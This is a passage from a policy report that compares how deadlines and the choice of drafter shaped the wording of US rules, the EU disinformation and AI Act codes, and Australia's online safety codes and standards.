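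The effect on timing is therefore much better established than the effect on safety. The evidence about the last stage is the most relevant to codes, because drug labels and codes both have to state risks in definite words, and a code's definitions and thresholds, like a label, are often settled last. But the FDA is a single expert agency that judges evidence against a legal standard, while a code's drafters negotiate with each other. The drafters' mistakes would also be harder to count, because no one keeps a record of them.

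### Deadlines for US agencies writing rules

US rulemaking is closer to drafting a code, because it produces a written rule. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines set by Congress or the courts make agencies faster, but only modestly. More important rules are more likely to have deadlines, which complicates comparison with rules that have none. Agencies with deadlines were also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which take effect without the usual public comment beforehand, and many courts excuse an agency that skips a required procedure because of a statutory deadline. This supports the worry that outsiders lose influence when time is short. They may have even less influence over a voluntary code, since often no law requires its drafters to consult anyone.

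Rules written quickly may also be less carefully prepared. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* compares scores for the economic analysis behind major US regulations. Interim final rules on homeland security under George W. Bush and on health insurance under Barack Obama had significantly poorer analysis than other major rules. The cause appeared to be a presidential priority combined with a very tight statutory deadline, as neither seemed to explain the difference alone. Ministers usually want a code quickly when the problem is already a political priority, so codes may often be written under the same conditions.

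Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied federal rules proposed over ten years. Agencies were more likely to finish a proposed rule if it had a statutory deadline, but they were also more likely to finish those rules after their own published target dates. If the same holds for industry codes, a deadline should make an industry more likely to produce one, but companies and officials should not rely on the announced date.

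Agencies themselves miss many of their deadlines. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, estimated that agencies met only 46% to 51% of statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, but nearly 80% of those set by courts. One reason is that Congress often sets deadlines too short to meet. Many are under two years, although agencies take 500 to 600 days on average just to turn a proposed rule into a final one. The other reason is that Congress cannot in practice sue a late agency, and its only direct remedy is to pass another law.

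Congress has sometimes backed a deadline with a "hammer provision", which attaches an automatic consequence to missing it. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the FDA's proposed labelling rules would become final if the agency failed to finish them on time. A government asking for a code could similarly publish the rules that will apply if industry doesn't produce an adequate one. In the bargaining model, this raises the probability of the law towards 100% and lets companies calculate what they would lose by refusing. It works only if the government would be content for the fallback rules to take effect.

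### Last-minute agreement in the laboratory

More time may not help negotiators much, according to laboratory experiments. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) had people bargain within a fixed time and found that many agreements came just before the deadline. When the bargaining conditions changed, this timing changed much less than the terms of the agreements. If drafting committees behave similarly, a government that doubles the time allowed may get the same rush later.

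*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, a 2019 experiment, varied how much time pairs had to reach a deal. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar regardless of the time allowed. But with less time, pairs failed to agree more often, especially if their first proposals were far apart, and they were less likely to agree on an equal split.

People in these experiments either agreed on how to divide a sum of money or failed, but drafters who cannot agree on a number can write a vague phrase instead. The extra failures that time pressure caused in the laboratory might therefore appear in a code as vague terms, especially where the companies began furthest apart. This is a guess, because the experiments did not allow vague agreements. It suggests that a government should set separate, earlier deadlines for the most contested definitions and thresholds, so that the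 drafters have to settle them while there is still time to reject the result.

### Two deadlines under the EU AI Act

Two groups were working on guidance for the EU AI Act. One wrote a code on marking AI-generated content, and the other was to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices.

Work on the marking code began in November 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies then had 53 days before the legal duty applied on 2 August. The European Commission (2026) reports that independent experts drafted the code, and that the Commission and the AI Board (representatives of the member states) judged it adequate. It also reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The signatories include Google,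 Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how demanding the code is. About half of the signatories are small or recently founded companies, and the list includes an airline, a jeweller and several news sites that use AI systems made by others. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm signs to avoid a law, but here the duty to mark content binds companies whether or not they sign, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signing is a cheaper and more predictable way to comply, because the European Commission intends to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Binding non-signatories also reduces free-riding. xAI, whose Grok tool was the subject of an EU investigation of the platform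 X in January 2026, is not on the Commission's list but is still bound by the duty.

Some of the code's commitments appear to be more precise than others. Providers of AI systems commit to combining several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file that shows where it came from), and an outsider could check a file for that. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a summary in IRIS Legal Observations, describes publishers as committing to "appropriate policies for human review or editorial control". The full code may define this more closely. If it does not, the deadline alone cannot explain the vagueness, because both parts had the same timetable. Different groups of experts wrote them, which may have made some difference, and a marking technique is probably also easier to specify than good editorial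 judgement.

The technical standards, by contrast, were very late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, citing the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, then moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

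The most obvious difference is the size of the task. The marking code covers one duty, while the standards must cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and more, for products that have little in common. The procedures also differed. The experts could finish the marking code over the objections of individual companies, whereas standards committees include many industry employees and work by consensus, so any determined group can slow them down. With so many differences, one pair of cases cannot show how much the choice of drafter mattered.

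Lateness also had different consequences for the code and the standards. If the marking code had been late, companies would still have had to mark their content from August, without the code's guidance, so most large providers had good reason to want it finished. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the law's deadlines, giving companies an extra 16 months for most high-risk systems and a year for those in regulated products. This matters even if nobody on the committees delayed on purpose. Companies that found the rules expensive had little reason to press for faster work, and they can reasonably expect that the next EU deadline of this kind might move too.

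## Choosing who writes the text

A government that wants a code can let the companies write it, or give the task to someone else and invite the companies to comment. The EU has tried both. Online platforms and advertisers wrote its 2018 code on disinformation in about four months, and independent experts wrote its code for general-purpose AI models in about nine months in 2024 and 2025.

### Platforms and advertisers draft a code on disinformation

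In April 2018 the European Commission called for a self-regulatory code against disinformation, meaning false or misleading information that people spread for profit or to deceive the public and that may cause public harm. A month later it convened a forum with two groups, described in its *Report on the implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018). The Working Group, made up of the major platforms, the advertising industry and large advertisers, would write the code. The Sounding Board, with members from the media, universities and civil society, could advise and then give an opinion. The code and the opinion both came out on 26 September.

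The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* has 15 main commitments, which cover advertising, fake accounts, help for users and access for researchers. In commitment 4, signatories promise to "use reasonable efforts towards devising approaches to publicly disclose" issue-based advertising, as opposed to advertising for a candidate or a referendum. In commitment 8, they promise to invest in technology that gives priority to "relevant, authentic and authoritative information where appropriate". In commitment 15, they promise to hold an annual event where academics, fact-checkers and companies can discuss disinformation.

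| Test | Issue advertising (4) | Authoritative information (8) | Yearly event (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each company that accepted the commitment | Each company that accepted the commitment | Each company that accepted the commitment |
| What do they do? | Make efforts towards devising approaches | Invest in technology | Hold an event |
| To what threshold? | "Reasonable" | None | One event |
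| By when? | None | None | Every year |
| What evidence shows it? | An annual report that "may" cover it | An annual report that "may" cover it | The event |

A company could keep commitment 4 without ever disclosing an advertisement, because it requires only an effort to think of ways to do so. The drafters had not agreed on what issue-based advertising was, and the promised efforts include writing a definition. Any spending would satisfy commitment 8, including money a company had already planned to spend on search rankings. The commitment to hold a yearly event is precise, since it passes all five tests, but weak, since the event costs almost nothing.

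Some of the other commitments are better. Commitment 6 obliges companies to publish their policies on the misuse of automated accounts where European users can find them, and anyone can check whether they have. Commitment 3 defines political advertising clearly, but it provides that disclosure "could include actual sponsor identity and amounts spent", so a company could leave out both.

*The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018) found that the platforms' text had "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives or KPIs" (key performance indicators), and no tool for compliance or enforcement. The Board concluded that the text did not meet the EU's definition of self-regulation and so was not a code of practice.

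Most of the text supports that verdict. Each signatory chose which commitments to accept, and the drafters allowed "different approaches to accomplishing the spirit of the provisions". A company could withdraw from the code, or from any single commitment, at any time by giving notice. If the other signatories concluded that a company was unwilling to keep its commitments, they could only invite it to leave. The trade associations that signed did not bind their members.

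The Board went too far in saying that nobody could monitor progress. The signatories promised a public report each year and a review by an outside organisation, though they would choose the reviewer themselves. Some of the Board's members also had their own interests, since news publishers compete with platforms for advertising. But anyone can confirm the main finding by reading the commitments.

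The Commission was more favourable, considering the code an appropriate framework and consistent with its own principles for self-regulation. It noted that the first signatories, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, accounted for a large share of online news distribution. Rejecting the text would have left the Commission without a code a few months before the European elections of spring 2019. It called the code a first step, asked for monthly reports before the elections, and warned that it might propose regulation if the first year's results were unsatisfactory.

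Ten weeks after the code came out, the Commission listed the information it would ask for under each commitment. It wanted the number of fake accounts each platform had identified and disabled, and the percentage of advertising contracts with clauses against placing advertisements on disinformation sites. The platforms could have written these measures into the code, so the subject matter does not explain why they were missing. For issue-based advertising, however, the Commission asked only for "information on progress on this commitment", so its officials did no better than the platforms. It argued that some aims, such as empowering consumers, cannot always be quantified. Its indicators supplied evidence, but none set a target for the platforms to meet.

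The text may be vague because the drafters ran out of time or because they preferred it that way. They left a central term undefined and promised to define it later, as people do when they run out of time. Other parts are exact. One clause lists the kinds of commercial information that signatories must not exchange, including purchasing strategy. Others specify how a company may leave, whom it must notify, and that every signatory must agree to any change. Lawyers can copy clauses like these from earlier agreements, so they don't prove much about time, but they do show that the drafters could be precise where precision protected them.

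The European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the Sounding Board, blamed the choice of drafter. Its director general, Monique Goyens, said in BEUC's *Disinformation* (2018) that platforms earning money from advertisements beside false stories were not well placed to tackle the problem. The signatories adopted a stronger code in 2022.

### Independent experts draft a code for AI models

The AI Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a code on general-purpose AI models, three months before the duties that the code would explain began to apply. If the code was unfinished on 2 August, or the Commission's AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules for every provider instead (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025, *The AI Act's GPAI Code*). Because the Commission did not have to do so, this was a weaker form of the hammer provisions that the US Congress has used.

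The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the chairs, the Office chose them partly for their independence, including having no financial interests, and gave them legal advice and organisational support. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could comment through meetings and surveys, and the first draft drew 354 written responses. Companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the chairs.

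The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July. The longest chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The chairs wrote this chapter assuming it would apply to between five and 15 companies.

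The drafters had less than five weeks to turn the responses to the November draft into the December one, because participants first needed time to comment. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they wrote that there had been "insufficient time to produce a more detailed proposal". They also warned readers not to assume that an unchanged passage was settled, since they might not have got to it yet. This is unusually direct evidence that a short timetable leaves gaps in a text, because it comes from the drafters themselves. They gave a second reason for the lack of detail, which was that they were still seeking agreement on the code's structure and principles.

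Even so, the December draft was much more precise than the disinformation code. The experts had produced it less than three months after the opening meeting, faster than the platforms had written their shorter code. Companies would have to reassess a released model at least every six months and keep records of serious incidents for at least a year. A proposed indicator would give outside testers access to a released model within 30 days of asking.

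### How the wording changed between December and July

The experts had almost seven more months after the December draft. Comparing that draft with the final *Code of Practice* (2025) shows what they changed.

| Subject | December 2024 draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Keeping incident records | At least 12 months | At least five years |
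| Outside testing before release | Only if a company cannot show that its model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to test it | Required, unless the model is similar to a safe one or the company cannot find a qualified tester |
| Acceptable risk | Each company defines an unacceptable level, on a common scale where possible | Each company defines its own measurable levels |
| Illegal discrimination | One of five risks that every company must assess | Each company decides whether it is a systemic risk |
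| Reviewing the company's safety framework | Every six months | Every 12 months |

Incident reporting improved most. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the December draft added little to that phrase. Under the final code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, and a company can plead exceptional circumstances. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The drafters noted that respondents had supported this commitment and mainly wanted it to be clearer, so they needed time to work out the details more than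 they needed to reach agreement.

Outside testing was much more contentious. The drafters reported that companies feared strict requirements would amount to official approval before release, in a field with few qualified testers. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. As a compromise, the December draft required testing in limited circumstances and let companies disagree with the testers' conclusions. The March draft narrowed the requirement, LexisNexis reports in *EU AI Act* (2025). Industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

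The European think tank interface proposed the opposite. It wanted outside testing by default, with an exemption only for a company that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified tester. The final text is close to this proposal. Its example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks). A company whose search fails must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Testers must also have enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which gives them a specific number to cite.

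The remaining exemption is large. A company can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model it already treats as safe, and it has no reason to expect materially greater risk. The comparison model doesn't need to have gone through the code's own assessment if it was on the market before the code came out, the company knows it well, and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption is still narrower than in the December draft, which let companies use any model on the EU market as the comparison.

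The text became more precise about how companies must assess risk, but left each company to decide what risk is acceptable. Each company must now divide most risks into measurable levels based on what a model can do, with at least one level above what its current model has reached. It must explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and hold back any model that fails. But the experts dropped the plan for a scale that would let outsiders compare companies, so two companies could assess equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the code. The safety margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk. That definition is of little use until the AI Office applies it to real cases.

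The list of risks shows the clearest loosening. The December draft required every company to assess the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of large-scale manipulation, of losing control of a model, and of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft moved fundamental-rights risks to an optional list. The drafters said that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, were better suited to these risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, countered in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws do not deal with the fundamental-rights risks that come from the models themselves.

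The final code restored part of what the March draft had removed. Companies must consider risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy when they compile their list of systemic risks, and describe to the AI Office how they chose which to include. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Since much weaker models can also discriminate, a company can easily argue for leaving discrimination out.

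The experts also removed the performance indicators in March, although the Sounding Board had complained in 2018 that the disinformation code had none. Many of the indicators measured paperwork. One counted the percentage of risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%, and a company could reach it by setting every level far too high. But some were worth having, including the 30-day limit for giving testers access to a released model, which the final measure on such testing lacks.

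Changing the safety framework review from every six months to once a year made the code weaker but no vaguer, since a yearly review is just as easy to check. The AI Office is mainly responsible for checking. A company must give it the full framework and a report on each model, but has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator may therefore have the evidence to check a commitment when the public does not.

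### Claims of industry influence

Kutterer and Karathanasis describe intense lobbying and new political tensions around the code. They report that the March draft came out late because the chairs wanted it to reflect participants' comments and be legally robust. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, warned that the draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". CAIDP complained that companies would have to publish little more than contact details. That is still largely true under the final transparency chapter, which only encourages companies to consider publishing more.

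The best evidence of influence is in the notes the experts attached to the December draft to explain their changes. The November draft would have required a company's report on a model to match the documents the company had used internally to decide whether to release it. Some respondents objected that this was onerous, and that legal departments might start to vet safety research before staff could do it. The experts dropped the requirement. The drug-testing laboratories had made a similar argument to the FDA about their quality units' reports. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits companies that would like to disclose less.

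The notes on outside testing also record concessions to the companies, yet the final requirement was stricter than the December one. The companies' workshops gave them access that other participants lacked, but the companies did not win every argument, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of capture. They may, however, have spent their effort on the provisions that would cost them most, in which case counting wins and losses would understate their influence.

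The Commission responded by stressing that independent experts had written the text. In a statement published with the final code, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote that it reflected comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, and had required "difficult trade-offs" and work within legal constraints. They still called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

The omission of whistleblower protections suggests that these constraints were real. Earlier drafts included them, but according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. The chairs evidently wanted stronger protection than the code provides, since their statement asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers on AI.

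### Who signed

A company that declines to sign the AI code still has the same duties under the AI Act. Kutterer and Karathanasis explain that it must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that signs could still be fined, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

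OpenAI and Mistral announced early that they would sign the code. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* records that by 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had also committed to signing, and that Meta had refused. Meta later signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, so it does not object to all such codes. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

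In 2018, a platform that left out one of the disinformation code's commitments had no equivalent duty outside the code, so it was free to do nothing about that subject. The companies' choices therefore determined how much the disinformation code covered, whereas in the AI code they mainly affect how a company proves that it has obeyed the law.

### Separating the drafter, the deadline and the statute

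The December draft is the most useful comparison because the experts had spent less time on it than the platforms had spent on their finished code. It was still more precise, which is evidence that a short deadline does not by itself produce wording as vague as the platforms'. The later changes suggest that more time can help where participants broadly agree and the text lacks detail, as with incident reporting. On discrimination and acceptable risk, the drafters used part of the extra time to leave more to the companies.

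Independent drafters probably helped because they did not need every company to agree. In 2018 the companies had to write a text they would all sign, and any later change needed every signatory's consent. The AI experts could hear an objection to outside testing, record it in a note, and require the testing anyway.

But they could do so largely because there was a statute. The companies were going to have legal duties from August 2025 whatever the code contained, so signing a demanding text was still attractive if it made those duties more predictable. In 2018 the Commission had said only that it might propose regulation if the disinformation code disappointed. In the terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, a law was certain in the first case and had a modest chance in the second. If independent experts had written a strict disinformation code, Facebook and Google could have declined to sign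 it.

The statute also settled some points in advance. It defines a serious incident, for example, so the experts could concentrate on how quickly companies should report one. AI companies had also begun to publish their own safety frameworks, and Soder and Prović find that the code largely formalises practices on which governments and companies had already converged. The platforms, by contrast, had only the Commission's objectives and an expert group's principles to start from.

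The two codes also cover different kinds of companies and subjects. The AI code's safety chapter is for a handful of companies that make similar products. The disinformation code had to suit social networks, a search engine, a browser maker and advertising associations, and it dealt with mostly legal speech, where precise rules can threaten free expression. Independent drafters of the disinformation code would have faced the same difficulties.

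The comparison suggests only that independent experts backed by a statute can write a fairly precise code in less than a year. It cannot show how much of that result is due to the experts. Australia's online safety codes come closer to testing the experts' effect, because industry associations wrote them under a statute.

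## Accepting, returning or replacing an industry draft

A regulator that dislikes an industry's draft needs something to replace it with. The European Commission had nothing ready in 2018, which helps explain why it accepted a disinformation code that the Sounding Board had condemned. In Australia, by contrast, the Online Safety Act 2021 let the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, accept a draft, return it with objections, or refuse it and write a binding rule herself.

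### How the procedure works

The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores and internet providers. The Commissioner must begin by sending trade associations a formal notice requesting a code because, as eSafety explains, the Act requires her to let the industry draft first. The associations write the code, consult the public and submit the draft.

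The Commissioner then decides whether the draft provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it does, she may register it, and it becomes enforceable across that section of the industry. She can write her own rule, called an industry standard, only if the draft fails this test. The maximum penalty is the same for breaking a code or a standard. It was nearly A$700,000 a day in 2023 and had risen to A$49.5 million per breach by 2025.

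"Appropriate community safeguards" is about as open a standard as "do not drive recklessly". It can work because the Commissioner decides what it means and publishes a summary of her reasons. In September 2021, seven months before the first request, eSafety also set out what it wanted from the industry in a paper with 11 policy positions on the codes. The regulator preferred "outcomes-based" codes, which state a result and let each company choose its methods, so any loose wording about methods was partly eSafety's own choice.

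Parliament can overturn a standard but not a registered code. Elected politicians therefore have less control over binding rules when companies draft their own than when a public official drafts them.

### The first round

eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes* gives the dates. On 11 April 2022 the agency asked six associations for codes on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In June it changed the due date. The associations consulted the public in September and submitted eight drafts, one for each section of the industry, on 18 November.

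On 9 February 2023 the Commissioner told the associations that the drafts were unlikely to pass, and sent them a letter about each one. iTnews' *eSafety rejects industry codes* reports that she called this their final opportunity to deal with her concerns. She gave them until 31 March, and they resubmitted all eight. On 31 May she refused two. She decided to register five others and postponed her decision on the search engine code.

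| Section of the industry | Result | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Code registered | December 2023 |
| Internet providers | Code registered | December 2023 |
| Equipment makers and suppliers | Code registered | December 2023 |
| App stores | Code registered | December 2023 |
| Hosting | Code registered | December 2023 |
| Search engines | Code redrafted, then registered | March 2024 |
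| Email, messaging, games and dating ("relevant electronic services") | Draft refused, standard written | December 2024 |
| Other apps and websites, and file storage ("designated internet services") | Draft refused, standard written | December 2024 |

Returning the drafts improved them considerably. In February the Commissioner thought none of the eight was good enough, but seven weeks later the industry had brought at least five up to standard. When she announced her decisions, she praised the industry's "significant amendments". She had a credible threat, since everyone knew she could write the rule herself, and she had told the associations in her letters what to change.

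The search engine code failed for a different reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT 12 days after the associations submitted their first drafts, and search companies soon began adding similar features. The Commissioner concluded that the draft did not deal with the risk that these features would produce fake child abuse images or terrorist propaganda, and she asked for a new version within four weeks. The new version took more than ten weeks, and she registered it on 7 September 2023. If she had registered the March version, the code would have been out of date before it took effect. A regulator can easily ask for changes like this before registration, when the industry still needs its approval.

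Refusing a draft took much longer because eSafety had to write the two standards, consult the public on them and give companies time to prepare. The standards took effect in December 2024, 32 months after the first request, whereas the first five codes took 20 months. Email, messaging and storage companies therefore went a year longer than social media companies without enforceable duties, although their drafts were the least satisfactory.

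This gave the industry a reason to submit weak drafts. The threat of a regulator's own rule is weaker when the rule would be delayed, as in Segerson and Miceli's model. If that rule will be no stricter than the code the regulator wants, and will arrive a year later, a company loses nothing by refusing to improve the draft. A regulator could reduce the industry's gain from delay by publishing its fallback standard along with its request for a code, as a kind of hammer provision.

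### A missing duty and the standard that supplied it

The Commissioner refused the two drafts mainly because they were weak. eSafety reports that the draft on designated internet services did not require storage services such as iCloud, Google Drive or OneDrive to detect known child sexual abuse material. The draft on relevant electronic services did not require email and some partially encrypted messaging services to do so.

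Known material is images and videos that investigators have already identified. A company can detect copies without anyone looking at users' files, by computing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and comparing it with a database. According to iTnews, the drafts the industry published in September 2022 required services such as social media and messaging to report and remove illegal material once they became aware of it. A storage company that never checks its users' files will seldom become aware of illegal material, so such a duty would have little effect on it.

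eSafety's 2024 standard for designated internet services added the duty to detect:

| Test | Refused industry draft | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Nobody | The storage company |
| What do they do? | No duty to detect | Detect and remove known child sexual abuse material |
| To what threshold? | None | Use "appropriate" systems, where technically feasible and reasonably practicable |
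| By when? | No date | From December 2024 |
| What evidence shows it? | None | Reports to eSafety, including on significant changes to the service |

The standard is much more demanding, but its threshold is open to interpretation. A company and the regulator, eSafety, could disagree about whether a system is appropriate or a method feasible. eSafety wrote this wording without needing any company's consent, so loose wording does not always come from industry drafters. A single required detection method would not have suited every service, and companies would have had to keep using it after better ones appeared. eSafety can interpret the threshold in its guidance, and a court can settle disputes.

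The standard also does not require companies to weaken end-to-end encryption, which lets only the users, and not the company, read a message or file. A service that encrypts files this way may still be unable to scan them, so the regulator did not obtain a general duty to detect.

### Why two drafts failed and six passed

The same steering group of six associations oversaw all eight drafts, which had the same deadlines and legal test. So neither the deadline nor the choice of drafter can explain why two were refused. Both covered private messages and files, where detection raises the hardest privacy questions and companies may lose customers if they scan.

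They also covered the two most varied sections. One combined email with dating sites and games, and the other combined most of the world's websites with file storage. An association drafting for such a mixture tends to write rules that suit every member. But variety does not fully excuse the omission, because the drafters could have imposed the duty on storage services alone.

The industry had a reasonable case for leaving the duty out. Checking every file means inspecting the files of millions of people whom nobody suspects of a crime, and a company that builds a system to find one kind of material could later face demands to search for others. In December 2022 Apple abandoned a plan to check photos on their way to iCloud, after privacy researchers objected. Where the law leaves such a question open, a company can fairly say that the public should decide it, not a committee of trade associations.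 That argument supports having the regulator or Parliament write that rule, and the procedure eventually passed the question to the regulator.

The industry could also point out that the regulator accepted six of its eight drafts, and that the first five took effect well before the regulator's own. Although Inman Grant had refused two drafts, she praised the registered codes as "a clear and agreed blueprint" when they took effect, according to eSafety's *Significant online safety milestone reached as Australia's world-leading industry codes commence*.

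Reset.Tech's comparison of codes on children's location data suggests the opposite, because the regulators' texts were stricter. The missing duty to detect is a similar example, and in one respect better evidence, because the industry's text and the regulator's replacement covered the same services in the same country. But Reset.Tech examined a proposal, and the associations strengthened their first-round drafts considerably before registration, so a comparison of finished codes might have shown a smaller gap.

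The Australian cases suggest that industry drafters will write an acceptable text on many subjects if a regulator can refuse it. They are more likely to fail on the rules that would cost their members most, so the regulator should be ready to write those itself.

### The second round: asking for more

Accounts differ on whether there are eight or nine Australian codes. The associations drafted eight in the first round and nine in the second, when they wrote separate codes for social media's main features and its messaging features.

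The second round covered material that adults may lawfully see but that can harm children, such as pornography, very violent content, and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In July 2024, eSafety asked for the codes by 19 December. eSafety records that the Commissioner then granted several extensions. The industry had asked for time to consider other regulation, including Australia's new minimum age for social media. It submitted drafts in February and March 2025.

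In April, even after the extra months, the Commissioner wrote that none of the drafts provided the necessary protection, and set a final deadline of 20 May. The Commissioner then accepted three of the nine, which covered search engines, internet providers and business hosting services.

The search code requires companies to use age assurance (checks that estimate or confirm a user's age) for account holders, and to show safety messages to people who search for suicide or self-harm methods. The code affects most adults in the country, but Parliament had no power to disallow it. When a regulator and industry drafters negotiate a binding rule, each can blame the other for an unpopular provision. In its statement on the codes, the agency stresses that the industry drafted them. The associations could reply that the Commissioner had told them their earlier text was too weak.

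The Commissioner asked for more commitments in the other six drafts. She wanted app stores and device makers to take more responsibility, because children first declare their ages there. She also wanted stronger protections around AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. School nurses had told eSafety about children as young as ten who spent up to five hours a day with chatbots, some of which led them into sexual conversations. These reports were anecdotes, but the Commissioner could ask the industry to deal with the problem without first proving how common it was.

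The regulator warned that she would write standards if the changes did not satisfy her. The industry agreed to make some of them, and in September 2025 she registered the remaining six codes, which include duties to restrict children's access to sexual and other harmful conversations with AI companions. She therefore got rules on a recent problem without writing a standard or waiting for a new law.

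The final codes may have been less strict than a standard would have been. A regulator that has already waited 14 months may register a worse text than it would have written itself. This regulator also had good reason to avoid standards, since the first two had taken about 19 months from refusal to enforcement. The industry knew this too. The power to replace a draft therefore gives a regulator less leverage when replacement is slow.

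### The Rickard review

The government had meanwhile asked Delia Rickard, a former regulator, to review the Act. In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, Rickard (2024) found that the codes and other existing measures had helped many people but were not enough to deal with the scale of online harm. She recommended a general duty of care, under which companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whether or not a code covered it.

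Codes would still exist, but the regulator would make them only where they were needed, for example after identifying a poor industry practice, and it could enforce the general duty without them. Rickard wrote that the regulator should "hold the pen" by writing the first draft itself and then consulting the industry, academics, civil society and other regulators. Parliament would be able to disallow these codes, as it already could with standards.

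She argued for moving the drafting because she expected it to take less time and to spare trade associations the cost of writing codes. The first round is only weak evidence that it takes less time. The standards took effect about 19 months after she refused the drafts, compared with 20 months from the first request for the first five codes. eSafety also had the advantage of starting with an industry text and two years of discussion. However, the standards covered the most disputed subjects, and they would probably have taken effect well before December 2024 if eSafety had begun writing them in April 2022.

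Rickard also said that codes should not create safe harbours, which are legal rules that treat a company following the code as having met the underlying duty. She argued that, between revisions of a code, someone will find better ways to protect people, and that companies should have a reason to adopt them. A company could ask the regulator to approve a better method that might breach the code. A general duty could in this way lead companies to do more than the code requires.

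She acknowledged that giving the regulator such flexible powers could let the number of codes grow until nobody could keep them up to date. Public consultation and built-in reviews would reduce the risk. She also did not want to waste the industry's work, so in section 5.9 of her report she encouraged the associations to finish the second round. She wrote that transitional arrangements would be needed to keep protections in place until a new system was ready. The associations finished the round, so the second-round codes were completed after an official review had recommended a different way of writing codes.

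The government answered 18 months later, on 14 April 2026. It supported the recommendation on codes "in principle", a category it used where it agreed with the aim but might prefer another method or need more time. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) said that rules "made by Government" might support the duty, subject to scrutiny by Parliament. Rickard had wanted the Commissioner to make them. The response did not separately adopt or reject her view on safe harbours.

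### What the 2026 law does to codes

The government published a draft bill dated 8 September 2026 and allowed comments until 22 September, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). Two weeks was a short time to study about 70 pages of legislation, though the public had an earlier chance to comment on a design paper published in May. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November, 11 weeks after the date on the draft.

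Australia's new online safety law replaces the industry codes, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), which cites the Parliamentary Library. The law takes effect in a year, and the codes and standards bind companies until then. An earlier plan, described in Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*, would have incorporated them into the new duty of care during that year. The Australian Government's draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), instead repeals the part of the Online Safety Act that provides for codes and standards. It preserves some existing agreements, guidelines and authorisations, but its transitional provisions do not mention codes.

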